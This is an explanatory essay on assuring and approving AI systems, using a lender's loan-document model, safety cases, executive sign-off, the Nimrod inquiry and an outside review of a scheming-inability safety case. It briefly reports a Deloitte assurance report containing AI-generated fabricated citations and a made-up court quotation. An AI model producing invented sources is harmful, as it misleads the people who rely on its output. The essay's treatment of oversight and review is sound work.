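Monitoring can reveal errors that case-by-case approval would miss. The column in Pharmaceutical Online, by a compliance consultant, describes a drug maker whose AI tool classified the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site's incidents were never rated higher than medium. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find them. The company now requires an assessment and a formal change before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

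A loan officer who sees 40 files a day would be just as unlikely to notice that the system undercounts income from one bank's statements. An observer could find the error within weeks, but only if somebody thought to compare refusal rates by bank. Finding it also wouldn't help the applicants the system had already wrongly refused, unless the lender reopened their files.

The Mills Review doesn't expect every use to reach the last level, and the lender doesn't have to choose one level for all its decisions. It could let the system approve loans within its limits while officers decide every refusal. With 10,000 refusals a year, that would take 2,500 hours, fewer than the abstention plan. Officers would also be making the decisions whose errors never show up in repayment records.

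## What should an executive see before signing?

Suppose the lender adopts the form and the scorecard, and a loan officer decides every application that the scorecard doesn't approve. The chief risk officer still has to sign, and the evidence is scattered across test results, contracts and other people's memories. An assurance case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing such cases automatically, describes an assurance case as a hierarchy in which evidence supports lower claims, and those claims support a top claim.

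The best-known kind is the safety case, which Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases*, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guide for its inspectors, also asks for arguments, the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Executives often get the evidence without the argument. A test that found 12 wrong results in 2,700 files is evidence about next year's applications only if the files were chosen at random and next year's applications resemble them. The case should state both assumptions so that a reader can dispute them.

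### A short case for the loan system

Nobody can test a claim like "the system is safe and fair". *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends a top claim that names the model version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. The lender's could read:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, version 4.2 of the model, running on the supplier's own service with instruction set 14, is acceptable for extracting facts from salaried people's applications for personal loans of up to £15,000. Its errors change the scorecard's result in fewer than 1% of these applications.

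The 1% comes from the lender's existing process. Loan officers read the same 2,700 test files without the model, and their mistakes changed the result in 27 of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of explicit baseline.

The first draft of the claim included freelancers. The model's errors changed the result for 12 of the 2,700 salaried applicants (0.44%) but for 6 of the 300 freelancers (2%), so the lender left freelancers' applications to its officers. A lender could abuse this step by dropping every group that happened to do badly, which would make the remaining figures look too good. Here the validator had named freelancers as a separate group before the test, so the exclusion is easier to defend.

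| Claim beneath the top claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Errors change fewer than 1% of results | 12 wrong results in 2,700 random files, with an upper bound of 0.7% | All the files date from September and October |
| No group of salaried applicants does much worse | 3 wrong results in 400 files with foreign payslips | The true rate for this group could be almost 2% |
| Refusal letters give the true reasons | Software copies the reasons from the scorecard, and staff found no mismatch in 300 letters | An officer might refuse for a reason that isn't on the scorecard |
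| The lender would notice a change to the model | 30 days' notice in the contract, and 50 test files every morning | A small change might affect none of the 50 |
| Staff can stop the system and work without it | In a drill, they stopped it in nine minutes and decided that day's files themselves | They borrowed a fifth officer for the day |

Engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that a decision-maker needs to know how much confidence a claim deserves and which doubts limit it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that an open doubt doesn't invalidate the case but shows where it needs more evidence or argument. Some doubts will stay open because more evidence can't settle them. In that paper's example, continued use of AI agents may change how employees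 behave in ways nobody can foresee. The lender has a similar doubt about whether its officers will stay careful, and it can respond by narrowing the claim, adding a control, or having a named person accept the risk.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why someone raised each doubt, how serious it is and, if it was later dismissed, on what grounds. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to create an illusion of rigour. A chief risk officer who hears that the team is "93% confident" will find the list of doubts more useful than the number.

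A single error can also make several rows of the table wrong. The first two rows depend on the same underwriters' labels, so both figures are too low if the underwriters misread foreign payslips the same way the model does.

Feakins and colleagues criticise most safety cases for advanced AI for arguing that a model is safe to release because its developer found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test, but they rely mainly on design decisions that make an accident unlikely. The lender can only partly answer this criticism, by explaining its own design decisions but not the supplier's. Its own include the check that quoted words appear on the cited page and the rule that only an officer can refuse a loan. The case should include these decisions alongside the test results.

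### Who attests to what

Executives at American public companies already sign reports that rest on other people's work. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. The section also makes them responsible for internal controls that bring them material information from others in the company.

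Many companies support this certificate with sub-certifications, in which employees sign for the information they supplied. The Act doesn't require them, but 92% of the 102 companies in a survey reported in EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) used them, and half had between 11 and 30 people sign. The lender could ask for four such statements:

- The lead developer confirms that the system in use is the version described in the case, and lists its known faults.
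- The validator confirms that the developers never saw the test files and that the report includes every result.
- The head of personal lending confirms that officers have the time and training to decide the cases they receive.
- The manager of the supplier's contract lists which of the supplier's assurances the lender has tested and which it has taken on trust.

Each person should attest only to what they know first-hand. Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, warned that sub-certifications don't replace a chief executive's own diligence, though some chief executives think a stack of them is enough for them to sign. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* adds that with so many signatures, nobody may know who is ultimately responsible. The lender's four statements should therefore support the chief risk officer's sign-off without dividing responsibility for it.

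The board may see little of this information. In the EY survey, 38% of companies didn't report on sub-certifications at regular meetings of the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. Only 12% put a written summary in the committee's papers, while 29% reported only unusual results. Directors who see only unusual results depend on someone below them to recognise a problem. Only 3% of companies asked employees whether they had used AI to prepare the information. The survey covers financial reporting, so boards may see more about AI systems through other channels.

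The comparison with accounts doesn't extend to the model itself. If a finance manager certifies sales of £3 million, an auditor can trace that figure to invoices and bank receipts. A model's reasoning has no such records, so nobody at the lender can truthfully attest that the model used only relevant facts. The supplier knows more about the model, but companies in the survey rarely asked outside vendors for sub-certifications. The chief risk officer is also approving decisions that the system hasn't made yet, whereas a section 302 certificate covers a period that has ended.

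An American appeals court held in 2023 that a section 302 certificate is an opinion. According to BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023), the court upheld the dismissal of investors' claims because they hadn't adequately alleged either that the officers disbelieved what they certified or that they had failed to make a meaningful inquiry. The lender's sign-off is also an opinion, so its value depends on the questions the chief risk officer asked before signing.

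### Questions that need no technical training

| Question | An answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| Which errors did the tests find, and what would they cost? | "None that matter", without a list |
| Which group of customers did worst? | "We only looked at the overall rate" |
| How do our own staff do on the same files? | "Nobody has measured that" |
| Who argued against approval, and what was their best point? | "Everyone agreed" |
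| What did the tests leave out? | "Nothing important" |
| What happens when the supplier updates the model? | "They would tell us", with nothing in the contract |
| Who can switch the system off, and when did they last try it? | "We would ring the supplier" |
| What result would make you withdraw your support? | "I can't think of one" |

An executive should see the answer to the first question in money as well as percentages. Suppose that in 9 of the 12 wrong results the scorecard approved an applicant it should have referred to an officer, and in the other 3 it referred an applicant it should have approved. At that rate, 36,000 salaried applications a year would lead to 120 mistaken approvals and 40 needless referrals. If a quarter of the 120 borrowers default and each default costs £4,000, the lender loses £120,000, and 30 people have a debt they couldn't afford. The referrals take only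 ten hours of staff time, but an officer who trusts the score might wrongly refuse the applicant.

Before signing, an executive should see more than agreement among the people who built the system, because they usually want to see it used. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what outsiders can find. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its models. They found that the case didn't define the severe harm it ruled out, or make clear whether "the AI model" included the tools and software around it. They also wanted the case to state how long it would be valid, and why, and what would make it invalid. They wrote three counter-cases against its conclusion. The reviewers had little contact with the company, so some of the missing material may exist internally.

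A lender can't spend four months of staff time on every system. It could give a senior underwriter three days to write the strongest one-page argument against approval, and the chief risk officer could read that page before the case in favour.

On how quickly a system can be switched off, the reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which deployed faulty code in August 2012. Within 45 minutes it had sent more than four million orders to the market, and it lost more than $460 million. The lender's system would process about 15 applications in 45 minutes, so stopping it in nine minutes is fast enough, and the greater danger is a fault that nobody notices for three months.

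### Approval that expires

The chief risk officer can give a conditional approval that limits how the system is used, lists the events that would stop or restrict it, and expires on a fixed date.

The limits repeat the top claim, so the software sends freelancers' applications to an officer. The remaining doubts can also become conditions. For example, staff might check every income figure from a foreign payslip until the validator has tested another 800 such files. A new model version suspends the approval until the validator has tested that version.

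*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) explains why these triggers matter more for AI than for older machinery. Traditional assurance cases assume that the system stays fairly stable, that the evidence does too, and that people manage the changes. AI agents challenge all three assumptions. The paper recommends that an assurance case track changed assumptions and the events that would invalidate the case. An article from the Hazards Forum adds that even a continuously updated system needs a fixed version when it is assessed.

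The lender's approval lapses on 30 June, and the system stops unless somebody renews the approval. ONR normally expects a full review of a nuclear safety case at least every ten years, which is far too long for a language model that its supplier may replace within months. ONR also expects an operator that can't justify running a plant until the next review to have a plan for shutting it down safely by a set date, and this expectation carries over better to language models.

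The lender should also settle the test for renewal before launch. Suppose underwriters check 50 random salaried applications a week, or 1,300 in six months. To keep the upper bound on the error rate below 1%, they can find at most six wrong results. But even if the true error rate stayed at 0.44%, they would find more than six over a third of the time. If they check 100 applications a week, the limit rises to 17, and the chance of exceeding it at the same error rate falls to about 1 in 20. If a sound system often fails the test, managers will soon start to waive the test.

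To show later that it took reasonable steps, the lender should keep the dated case, the questions and answers, the argument against approval and the reply to it, and logs showing that the conditions worked. A record that the chief risk officer removed freelancers from the claim is better evidence of oversight than a file in which nobody disagreed.

### The aircraft that was safe on paper

The main objection to safety cases is that people write them to reach a conclusion they have already accepted. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, raised this objection after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe and the aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

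People assumed the RAF Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so its safety case became a tick-box exercise. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed XV230 was both. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Ministry of Defence outsourced the whole safety case and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. None of the staff who flew and maintained the aircraft helped write it, and very few knew it existed.

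A 300-page file on the loan system could fail in the same way, with the foreign payslips in an appendix that nobody reads. Haddon-Cave recommended short, plain documents that organisations write themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", because their purpose should be to manage risk rather than assume safety. According to UK MAA (2014), a Military Aviation Authority presentation, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

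The lender can apply this idea without using its name by asking for a written explanation of how the system could harm applicants and what controls each harm. Loan officers should help write it. The chief risk officer could also spend a day watching them work, since the Hazards Forum article suggests that an experienced inspector may learn more from a day on site than from a document.

These remedies need constant upkeep. The inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash criticised bureaucratic, compliance-driven safety cases years before Haddon-Cave did. The nuclear regulator, ONR, was still trying to turn safety cases back into working documents in 2026, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*. The reset is also meant to help the government get reactors built faster and more cheaply. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use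 them properly.

### A review with invented references

An outside review doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the evidence. In December 2024 an Australian government department hired Deloitte for A$440,000 (Newsday, 2025) to examine a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes the work itself as an "independent assurance review".

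Deloitte's 237-page report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the problem when he saw that the report credited a law professor with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

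Deloitte also said the corrections didn't affect its findings. If so, the false references never supported those findings. Anyone could have caught these errors before publication by looking up the sources. The lender's assurance case could contain similar errors, particularly if staff draft it with a language model. ONR expects a safety case to state where its authors used AI, and the chief risk officer should ask for the same disclosure.

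The chief risk officer should also check some of the evidence personally. If one in ten references in the file is false, checking ten at random has a 65% chance of exposing at least one, and checking 29 has a 95% chance. If any reference is found to be invented, the approval should wait until someone has checked all the others.
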